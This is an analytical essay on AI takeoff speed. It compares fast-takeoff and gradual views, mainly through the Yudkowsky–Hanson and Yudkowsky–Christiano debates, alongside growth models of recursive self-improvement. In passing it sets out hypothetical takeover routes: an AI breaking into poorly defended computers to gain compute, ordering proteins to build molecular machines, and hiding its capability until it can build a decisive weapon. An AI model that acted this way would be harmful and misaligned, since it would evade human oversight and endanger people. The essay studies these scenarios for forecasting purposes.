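# Language models and fast-takeoff predictions: progress that came sooner and more gradually than expected

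## The question, and the different meanings of "fast" and "smooth"

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI far beyond it, which most writers call superintelligence. A small group of researchers and bloggers has argued since at least 2008 about how long this transition will take. Those who expect a fast takeoff think AI will stay weak for a long time and then, within days, months or at most a few years, become something humans cannot compete with. Gradualists think slightly weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time the strongest AI arrives.

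Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its competitors, now dominate the field, and they have recently improved faster than nearly anyone forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

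That seems to support the people who had warned that powerful AI might catch everyone unprepared, but they had described a weak program turning into a superintelligence over a weekend. Instead, each generation of models was somewhat better than the last, and the public could try most of them.

Both sides now claim support. On LessWrong, where much of the argument has taken place, some participants say the gradualists have largely won, because AI became a significant presence in the world well before any superintelligence. Others count the combination of very capable models and little change in the wider economy as evidence for the fast-takeoff side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that progress was faster than even the people who predicted fast progress expected.

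### The two camps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast-takeoff view, debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes the subject of the debate as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. The debaters nicknamed this process "foom". Its more formal name is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next.

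The blogger Scott Alexander later retold the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions over decades and no single moment of change. He also thought that the first human-like AIs would be uploaded human brains, which now looks wrong. Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, restated and extended the gradualist case in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on that essay in an online chat and then debated Christiano directly; the transcript is Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

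The two camps overlap more than their labels suggest, and by late 2026 they were hard to tell apart by their predicted dates alone. Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three around the time of that exchange, according to Astral Codex Ten. In November 2026 he told the interviewer in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. MIRI has kept its view of what happens once AI reaches the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written on the institute's behalf, says that AI of human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence.

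### Language models and scaling

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, a program gives it a passage, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough training on enough text, the network has picked up grammar, many facts, and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

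Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, more text and more computation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. As a model is scaled up, its average error in predicting text falls along a fairly regular curve. This is one reason to expect gradual progress, but not a conclusive one, because a particular skill can still improve suddenly while the average error falls steadily. In Alexander's description of the fast-takeoff worry, developers may keep multiplying the parameter count by a hundred, get an incremental improvement most times, and one time get a system that conquers the world.

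"Scaling" has also come to mean more than increasing size. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text; reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at a task; test-time compute, which gives it longer to work on each question; and agent scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. A developer can scale up any of the four gradually.

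### Five quantities under two words

"Fast" and "slow" run together at least five different things, and much of the disagreement about who was right comes from sliding between them.

The *timeline* is the expected date at which AI reaches a stated level, such as matching top human experts. "Probably by 2030" is a timeline, and it is compatible with either sudden or gradual progress before and after that date.

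*Pace* is how quickly measured capability rises per year at a given time. If last year's best model solved 30% of a set of hard problems and this year's solves 60%, the pace on that set was 30 percentage points per year. Two forecasters can agree on the pace and still have different timelines because they disagree about how much further capability has to rise.

*Continuity*, or smoothness, concerns the size of the steps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counts a discontinuity when a single advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above the extrapolated trend. It expresses the size in years of past progress, so a chess program that gained in one release what its predecessors had gained in ten years would be a ten-year discontinuity. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also counts a sudden jump in the *rate* of improvement.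 Suppose a trend climbs steadily for years and then, without any leap, starts climbing five times as steeply. That change is a discontinuity under the essay's definition but not yet under the AI Impacts one, and there may never be one in the AI Impacts sense if the steeper climb comes from many small advances.

Continuity also depends on what one measures. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The AI's IQ grows at the same rate throughout, yet people living through the change would not call it smooth.

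The *duration of takeoff* is the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If an AI matches human researchers in March and far surpasses them by September, takeoff lasted six months. This is the classic meaning of "takeoff speed", which Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, traces to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cotra finds both endpoints hard to pin down and prefers to measure progress in physical technologies, such as batteries and robotics, once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human rate, these fields make in each calendar year. On a typical fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On a typical slow view, takeoff takes years because the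 feedback loop also has to run through the physical world, with automation of everything AI depends on.

The fifth quantity is *how far the world changes before the strongest AI exists*. Christiano measures it by the growth of world economic output. Yudkowsky thinks the world may change very little before then. According to Astral Codex Ten, he has seriously suggested that the world could end before self-driving cars go on sale to ordinary people. The reasoning is that regulators can keep a working self-driving car off the road for years, but regulation would not delay a catastrophe. The technology could then advance in small steps while daily life still looked ordinary until the end.

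These quantities influence each other, but none determines the others. For example, continuous progress can still produce a short takeoff. If superintelligence requires three times as much computation as matching human experts, and developers triple their computation every year, takeoff lasts one year with no jump in progress. The AI safety organisation CeSIA also writes in its textbook that even a fast takeoff could be continuous.

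When AI arrives and how long takeoff lasts are also separate questions. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out the case for a view it attributes to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: AI should come soon and then develop slowly, because time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk hold an extreme version of this combination, expecting human-level AI within a few years and hardly any takeoff afterwards. She also notes that people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by "human-level", which makes takeoff look longer. Changing the definition of the starting point can therefore turn a fast takeoff into a slow one without changing any prediction about the world.

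### How a smooth path can arrive first

Progress can come both sooner and more gradually, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose an index of AI capability is at 1 today, with 100 for the level of top human experts and 10,000 for superintelligence. On the smooth path, the index doubles every two years. On the other two paths, it grows by 10% a year and then jumps to 10,000 within twelve months, after year 20 on one path and after year 30 on the other. The numbers are invented, and only the order of events matters.

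| Year | Smooth path | Jump after year 20 | Jump after year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 128 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 21 | 1,448 | 10,000 | 7.4 |
| 27 | 11,585 | 10,000 or more | 13 |
| 31 | 46,341 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 |

The smooth path passes the level of human experts in year 14, well before either jump. It then takes about 13 more years to reach superintelligence, while the jumping paths take less than one. The smooth path therefore has the earlier timeline and by far the longer takeoff. Whether it reaches superintelligence first depends on when the jump comes, since it gets there later than the path that jumps after year 20 but sooner than the path that jumps after year 30.

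Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this in 2021. One heading in Christiano's essay was "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because if the date of superintelligence is held fixed, AI does more, earlier, on a gradual path. Yudkowsky called the phrasing "disingenuous". He replied that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable is not fixed, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from the present. In the graph he considered correct, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaches its own peak afterwards. That is the situation with a jump after year 20. Christiano's claim is sound given its assumption, but Yudkowsky was right that it depends heavily on that assumption, since the shape of a curve does not determine its date.

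There is still an argument that smooth paths should tend to be early ones. On a smooth path, developers can use AI to build better AI for years before very capable AI arrives, while on a sharp path AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, offers this as a weak expectation about the average case. That caution seems right, because the argument requires early, mediocre AI to speed up AI research. If the help is negligible until the systems are very good, a smooth path has no head start.

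### A bad name and what it cost

Raemon's main complaint is about vocabulary. For a long time Raemon took "slow takeoff" to mean a takeoff that was further in the future. This was an easy mistake to make because Christiano, who popularised the term, expected takeoff to be both smoother and later. Raemon thinks this confusion led people on LessWrong to misunderstand each other for years, and that policymakers might also conclude that a "slow" takeoff leaves plenty of time. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or the older "soft" and "hard", and rejected "continuous" and "discontinuous" only because they had too many syllables for people to adopt.

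One reader agreed with Raemon's complaint but took "fast" to mean the slope of the curve. By that definition, a smooth takeoff that arrives early is sooner, not faster, and Raemon's own title misuses the word. The same reader suggested describing takeoff as rapid or gradual and its onset as soon or late, which would have prevented most of the confusion.

People have disagreed about labels since the start of the debate. In his 2008 reply to Hanson, *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objected to using one word, "singularity", for the arrival of human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI. Anyone who accepts this grouping has nearly accepted Hanson's conclusion that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones.

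### The two claims

A common view is that writers who predicted a fast takeoff were right about the speed of progress but wrong about how gradual it would be. These two claims need different evidence.

The first is *vindication on speed*, the claim that AI came sooner than most people expected and that this counts in favour of the fast-takeoff writers. AI's early arrival is a matter of timeline and pace, but these writers' distinctive belief was about the duration of takeoff. Someone can believe in a three-month takeoff that begins in 2090. The early arrival is to their credit only if they said beforehand that AI would come early, or if their model made an early arrival more probable than the gradualists' model did.

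The second is *concession on gradualness*, the claim that the steady improvement of language models counts against the fast-takeoff writers and that they ought to admit it. They can reply that abrupt change was only ever supposed to begin once AI can do AI research itself. On this threshold model, years of smooth progress below the threshold are weak evidence about what happens above it. The strength of the reply depends on what these writers expected to happen below the threshold. If they expected AI to remain feeble and marginal until the last moment, they were wrong about that, even if the jump is still to come.

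## What fast-takeoff writers predicted before 2022

Most passages people now quote for or against the fast-takeoff view come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (May 2008) includes a diagram of the range of possible minds. *Hard Takeoff* and *What I Think, If Not Why*, two of his posts from the debate with Hanson that December, contain the main argument. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which he wrote for MIRI, restates it at length. Alexander described a one-month takeoff in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post about the founding of OpenAI.

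| Text | Date of arrival | Length of the jump | Progress before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My Childhood Role Model* | None | None | Not discussed |
| Yudkowsky's headline claim in the 2008 debate | "At some point" | Hours or weeks | Not discussed |
| *Hard Takeoff* | None | No figure | Possibly slow, until AI can do AI theory |
| *What I Think, If Not Why* | None | Two years would still count | Lasts until AI can improve itself strongly |
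| Yudkowsky (2013) | Probably unknowable | Fast by human standards | Slow but steady so far |
| *Should AI Be Open?* | None | One month | The month starts at the level of a cow |

### Between a few hours and two years

In the debate, Yudkowsky said a fast, local increase in AI capability was likely. "Fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and "local" meant inside one project rather than across the whole economy. He thought the resulting AI would soon produce technology that humans would need decades to develop. It might, for instance, order custom proteins over the internet and use them to build molecular machines.

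In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky allowed for a longer jump, writing that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". He measured time in computer operations. A processor core running at two billion steps a second completes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky considered that range narrow and thought a self-improving AI would most likely fall outside it, either progressing very slowly or finishing before people could respond.

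Hanson pointed out that the longer figure mattered, because if a two-year jump became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but has happened before. Another commenter objected that AI would at first improve at a human pace, because humans would do all the work of improving it, possibly for many years. Language models developed in roughly this way.

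Fast-takeoff predictions include timescales as different as a few hours and two years, so anyone testing them has to say which prediction they mean. *Superintelligence 6* quotes Bostrom's book, which defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days and a moderate one as lasting months or years. Yudkowsky's two-year case would be moderate by those definitions.

Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI upwards, but Alexander's version starts lower. Alexander wrote that it would be a hard takeoff if someone had a toy AI as smart as a cow on January 1, and by February 1 it had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and begun to build a ring around the sun. That month includes all the progress from cow-level to human-level AI, which makes the example the clearest statement in these texts about AI below the human level. Language models did not develop that way.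 However, Alexander offered the example as a definition and credited the worry to "Bostrom et al". The post is about what OpenAI should do if the worry is correct.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky used to draw two lines when he lectured on the intelligence explosion. The first showed the everyday scale of intelligence, which ran from the village idiot to Einstein. The second placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and extended far to the right, towards imaginary minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter.

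The distances in the diagram stand for differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by what Yudkowsky calls "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee could not tell them apart. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said Einstein should be far off to the right, and *My Childhood Role Model* is largely a reply to him.

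Many readers have taken the diagram as a prediction that AI would pass from the dullest human to the cleverest in hours or days. On that reading it was a poor prediction, because many AI systems have stayed between the two for years. Others take it as a claim about how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's, and nothing language models have done so far is evidence against that.

The essay supports the second reading, since neither line in the diagram measures time. To infer a duration, one has to assume that developers cross equal distances in design space in roughly equal times. This could easily be false, because a small change in design may need far more computation or data, or be hard to find. Strong and weak language models share most of their architecture, as the diagram would suggest, but it still took years to get from one to the other. Readers did have reason to infer a duration,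 since Yudkowsky drew the diagram in lectures about an intelligence explosion and believed the crossing would be quick.

### Recursive self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses humans at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky adds that evolution improved brains at a roughly steady or slightly accelerating rate, and that those brains then accumulated knowledge roughly exponentially, but nobody could use the knowledge to redesign the brain. An AI, by contrast, could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with and use the better ones to look for the next improvement.

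Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total returns grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it, the growth rate is proportional to what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so total returns grow exponentially, *y* = e^(*mt*). He expected a long chain of such loops either to peter out, because improvements stop producing further improvements, or to explode. A gentle takeoff would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

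One reader called this a false dichotomy, because *m* can take any value. The objection is a good one, because the speed of recursive self-improvement depends on *m*. The doubling time is about 0.69/*m*, so a return of 7% a year doubles capability in ten years, while a return of 7% an hour doubles it in ten hours. Yudkowsky offered no estimate of *m*. He wrote in the same post that nobody could calculate the trajectory, and that he would stick to qualitative predictions.

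Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2013 with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of *k* new neutrons, and if *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. At the same *k* without late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An observer who knew only the graph of past output, and kept adding uranium, would have had no warning of a sudden increase.

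If AI works like this, its progress can look unremarkable right up to the threshold. While *k* is below 1, each improvement the AI finds leads to less than one more, so progress depends mostly on human researchers. If *k* rises slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. An explosion requires *k* to be well above 1 and the returns to come quickly.

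Yudkowsky was unsure how capable an AI had to be before strong self-improvement began, and in *New report*, the post that announced his 2013 work, he called this question "the great open uncertainty". He expected the "real FOOM" once AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on the subject. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he put the start of strong self-improvement at that point or "probably considerably before" it. His median guess for the threshold in 2013 was an AI well beyond an improved compiler (a program that translates and optimises code) but significantly weaker than many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a very wide range.

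Yudkowsky also considered the possibility that AI contributes very little to its own improvement until it can compete with human computer scientists. This is the threshold model, so its defenders did not invent it after language models arrived. But it was only one of the possibilities he listed, and he thought an intelligence explosion might well start from an AI much less intelligent than a human computer scientist.

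He used Laplace's rule of succession to reason about the next AI design. After *n* trials without an event, the rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the event will happen on the next trial. If ten successive designs had each gone further than anything before without causing an intelligence explosion, the next design would have a 1 in 12 chance of causing one, and the chance that at least one of the next twenty would do so is about 65%. Each harmless generation of language models lowers these probabilities slightly, but not to zero.

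*Hard Takeoff* describes another route to a jump, which does not require AI to understand AI theory. Yudkowsky imagines a mediocre AI, running on a thousand processors, that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if it then improves itself only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and each improvement speeds up the next. This route depends on a lot of spare computing power, so it looks less plausible for language models, whose developers already spend heavily on computation.

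### Humans and chimpanzees

The second argument comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA by Yudkowsky's figure, and their brains have broadly the same anatomy, yet only humans have science. So a modest change in design may have produced an enormous change in ability. If AI development reaches a similar point, a few last adjustments could turn a mediocre system into an extremely capable one.

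Alexander wrote that evolution took about twenty million years to get from "cows with sharp horns" to "hominids with sharp spears", and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He invented a rough scale of the evolutionary work involved, on which a nematode worm scores 1, a cow 90, a chimpanzee 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and a modern human 100. Nearly all the differences that matter in practice fall between 99 and 100. He suspected that crude factors limit human intelligence, such as how large a head can fit through the birth canal. He thought programmers might need deep ideas only to reach the level of a cow, and could then reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many as that.

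This argument implies more plainly than the others for a jump that AI below human level should be nearly useless for intellectual work. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, transcribed in their book of the exchange, Yudkowsky said that if you take a little out of the human architecture, the result is "just not in the running" as an ally or a competitor, just as there is no branch of science in which chimpanzees do better than humans.

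In 2008 he had been more careful, writing that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because evolution had time to add many changes one after another. He also considered that early humans might have gained new motives, such as curiosity, rather than new abilities. If so, there would be no jump in AI, and it would be more effective at earlier stages than evolution suggests.

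Readers at the time had another explanation for the gap between chimpanzees and humans, arguing that humans draw much of their power from language and culture, which accumulate outside any one brain. Language models fit this explanation well. They learn from text that people have accumulated over centuries, so they can be useful without first crossing whatever gap separates a chimpanzee from a human. For example, models that still fall short of human experts can help write computer programs, which a chimpanzee cannot do.

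### A simple core of intelligence

Both arguments rest on the belief that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights, as Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He contrasted this with Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. In his view, a mind built on the right principles would need few facts at the start because it could learn the rest.

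Ben Garfinkel, who argues against deferring to Yudkowsky on AI risk, lists Yudkowsky's supporting reasons in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*: the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, the brain did not look very complicated to him next to a computer operating system, and natural selection, a simple process with no foresight, produced the human mind.

If the core of intelligence is simple and still missing, a small team could find it and transform the world. Yudkowsky used a borrowed phrase for this scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement." In this scenario, a few programmers combine some new insights with published ones, and their AI becomes smart enough to reprogram itself. AI built without the new insights stays weak, however much data and hardware it gets. According to Garfinkel, when Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic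 output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week once the AI had nanotechnology.

Garfinkel thinks AI progress since then fits Hanson's side better, because Hanson stressed computing power and "content", meaning data and accumulated knowledge. That seems right about how AI would be built, since large companies reached today's systems by training on huge amounts of text with huge amounts of computation. It is a weaker argument about what comes next, because researchers have found ways to train equally good models with far fewer resources. Better ideas can still substitute for hardware, and somebody could find a much better one.

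The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and Rob Bensinger of MIRI came close to the central disagreement in a 2021 follow-up to the debate with Christiano. Shah saw no reason to think the human brain was different in kind from existing neural networks, so he would start from how often new technologies have made sudden, large differences, which he put at perhaps one time in twenty. Bensinger replied that we can learn little from such base rates when a new mechanism is involved. Someone in 1800 could not have estimated the power of a nuclear bomb from the history of boats and buildings. Both reason well from their premises, but they disagree about whether general intelligence is a new mechanism or more of what neural networks already do.

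### The dates that failed

When he was younger, Yudkowsky published predictions with dates that were much too early. Garfinkel's essay quotes Yudkowsky's guess, last revised in 1999, that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky expected people to misuse it deliberately and wanted superintelligence to come first. In 2001 he expected his group, the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), to build an AI that would surpass humans by 2020 at the latest, and most likely in about 2008 or 2010. The institute also announced a new programming language, Flare, for building it. As late as 2005 he seems to have believed that a very small team could create general AI with a theory he was working on.

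Garfinkel admits he chose bad predictions on purpose and says a full survey would look better. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote the nanotechnology forecast, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Still, these predictions gave explicit dates, which people who now credit him with foreseeing AI's early arrival seldom mention.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had changed his approach. He gave the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something we would like to know but probably cannot. That was a reasonable view, but it was not a prediction that AI would come sooner than others thought.

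### What the 2021 debate predicted about language models

Yudkowsky debated Christiano in 2021, a year after GPT-3 came out. Christiano repeatedly asked for a question about the near future on which they would disagree. Yudkowsky described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. He said they would both predict the next few years by "extrapolating straight lines while those are available".

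If so, the steady improvement of language models favours neither of them, because both would have given it the same probability. But Yudkowsky also said that trends might continue or might break, while Christiano expected breaks to be rare. Christiano suggested a way to score this difference. Suppose they find five independent surprising events, and Yudkowsky gives each a 20% chance while Christiano gives each 5%. If none of them happens, Christiano will have given that outcome a probability of 0.95^5, or 77%, and Yudkowsky 0.8^5, or 33%. The evidence then favours Christiano by a factor of about 2.4.

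Apart from a question about the mathematics olympiad, Yudkowsky and Christiano found hardly any AI events to assign probabilities to. Years of smooth progress are some evidence for Christiano's view, but nobody can say how much, because Yudkowsky seldom said how likely he thought a sudden break from the trend was.

Christiano and Yudkowsky examined one past surprise in detail, the success of DeepMind's programs at the board game Go. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By DeepMind's estimate, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to sixteen years of progress at the earlier rate in about five years. Christiano first put it five years ahead of the trend, then recalculated and got about ten. He argued that this was possible because few people had worked on Go, so large gains were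 still available to anyone who invested. He expected jumps to become rarer in language models, which had become an industry with big budgets. Yudkowsky thought that people who like smooth graphs can usually find one afterwards. The Go result shows that AI can improve suddenly, but it is consistent with Christiano's model, which allows for jumps in fields that have had little investment.

Yudkowsky was more definite about how useful language models would be. He said that GPT-3 had few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", and compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations and is "economically almost worthless". He argued that having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism does not give you even 10% of the impact. This was one reason he expected the world to change little before the strongest AI arrives. He allowed for exceptions,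 such as a sudden spread of machine translation, and thought romantic chatbots might earn a billion dollars a year before cars could drive themselves anywhere.

This is a prediction about language models, and it does not depend on the slope of any capability graph. Christiano expected systems somewhat weaker than the strongest AI to be worth a great deal. If such systems do large amounts of skilled, paid work, that counts against Yudkowsky even if a jump comes later. But Yudkowsky also blamed regulation, and thought that a world with open borders and without strict limits on housing and medicine might well double its output before the end. A small effect on the whole economy could therefore be due to regulation or to the limits of the AI systems. Software is a better test of the prediction, because few rules stop a company from using AI to write code.

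## What growth models say about early, gradual progress

Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" is the best-known attempt to link the speed of AI progress to its smoothness. It argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than the strongest one would also have almost as big an effect, so weaker systems should already have changed the world a great deal by the time the strongest one arrives. On this view, a slow takeoff means more progress before the strongest AI arrives.

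Christiano thought the comparison between humans and chimpanzees was the best argument against his view. His answer, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could improve those abilities enormously. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to have a sales department, then sells millions of units as soon as it opens one. A company that cared about profit would already have had a sales department.

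Yudkowsky replied that brains selected for chipping flint could also design nuclear plants, so designs that generalise this widely exist and AI researchers could find one too. Both points can be true, because an industry that searches for improvements is less likely to overlook a huge one but may still miss one that is hard to find.

### The four-year test

Christiano also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. The version that AI Impacts quotes adds that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output now grows just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year.

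This test largely measures the pace of growth rather than its smoothness. A comment under the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, considers the simplest case, in which AI can fully replace human workers and total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as humans to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, which nearly doubled the total, and ordinary growth in human output supplied the rest. Tripling is therefore roughly the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. The table extends the calculation to other growth rates, with human output fixed at 1.

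| Yearly multiple of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Multiple of total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

AI output grows smoothly and exponentially in every row, but the last two rows still count as fast takeoffs. Even at the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, total output grows by only about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before the year in which it doubles, and the first of those rates is normal for an economy.

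The commenter had raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with almost all of the probability in cases close to the boundary. One argument for a slow takeoff was that humans and AI produce more together than separately, so AI should raise output before it can replace anyone completely. Another participant thought this effect was small enough to ignore.

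Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's framing is misleading about dates because it treats the arrival of superintelligence as fixed. He also thought economic output was the wrong thing to watch. Christiano had described the fast scenario as growth that accelerates from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% until the world ended.

Concealment, like regulation, could keep output from reflecting an AI's capability. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, so its best strategy is to look unimpressive for a year. Output would then stay on trend while capability rose smoothly, and the four-year test would wrongly suggest a jump in the technology.

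### A growth equation without a break

The same thing can happen to capability itself. Let *C* be the capability of AI, and suppose it grows in proportion to its own square:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*²

One factor of *C* represents ordinary compounding, as in Yudkowsky's bond example. The second makes the growth rate itself rise as AI improves, because better AI does better research. If *C* is 1 at the start and *k* is 0.1 a year, the solution is *C* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*). Capability reaches 2 in year 5, 10 in year 9 and 100 in year 9.9. The first doubling takes five years, the second takes two and a half, and the third takes fifteen months. The formula gives infinity in year 10, so it must stop applying before then.

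If 10 is the level of top human experts and 100 is superintelligence, takeoff lasts about eleven months, after nine years of gradual progress, and the curve has no break. If economic output rises in step with capability, this path is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output doubles between years 2 and 6, before it first doubles within a single year, between years 8 and 9. The same path is also a fast takeoff by the two-year limit that Yudkowsky allowed in 2008.

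*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses a general model in which capability, *C*, grows at a rate proportional to *C*^*r*. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date if *r* is above 1. Economists' models of research include two effects that lower *r*: researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts, and ideas get harder to find.

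Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and *C* measures how efficiently it uses them. Then the exponent is *r* = 1 + λ − β, where λ is at most 1 and falls as more work is duplicated, and β is above 0 and rises as ideas get harder to find. An exponent of 2 is the limiting case in which no work is duplicated and ideas don't get harder to find. Below 2, the curve still reaches infinity if λ is larger than β, but it takes longer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same condition as λ/β > 1 and describes the evidence on whether software research meets it as inconclusive.

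Ord's main criticism is that these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a developer has to finish one improvement before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth can accelerate but never reach infinity at a finite date, however much each generation adds. The next table compares the continuous equation with a version in which each generation takes a year and adds 0.1*C*², and with exponential growth that starts at the same rate.

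| Year | Continuous feedback | One-year generations | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 12 | – | 20 | 3.3 |
| 14 | – | 398 | 4.1 |

One-year generations delay superintelligence by about four years and make progress less smooth. The first new model is 10% better than its predecessor, while the fourteenth is almost seven times better, which most people would call a jump. With shorter generations, the same feedback produces faster and smoother progress.

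Generation times differ widely between kinds of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that developers can use better software for further research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. Ord expects generation times to shrink for a while and then reach a floor. Growth would accelerate while generation times are shrinking, then continue as a much faster exponential, and eventually level off.

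It is hard to tell from the early years which of these paths the world is on. In year 5 the three columns are at 2, 1.8 and 1.6, and measurement error could easily hide that difference. Ord makes the more general point that returns over a limited period cannot show whether a process will explode.

### Automating research one task at a time

To illustrate the threshold model, suppose research is a list of tasks and AI does a share *f* of the work instantly. The rest takes as long as before, so research runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating 50% of the work makes research twice as fast, 90% makes it ten times as fast, and 99% makes it a hundred times as fast.

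In the growth equation, if AI takes over another ten percentage points of the work each year, the automated share after *t* years is *f* = 0.1*t*, and the speed of research is 1/(1 − 0.1*t*). Most of the acceleration therefore comes in the last year, so steady automation looks like a threshold even without a sudden improvement in AI.

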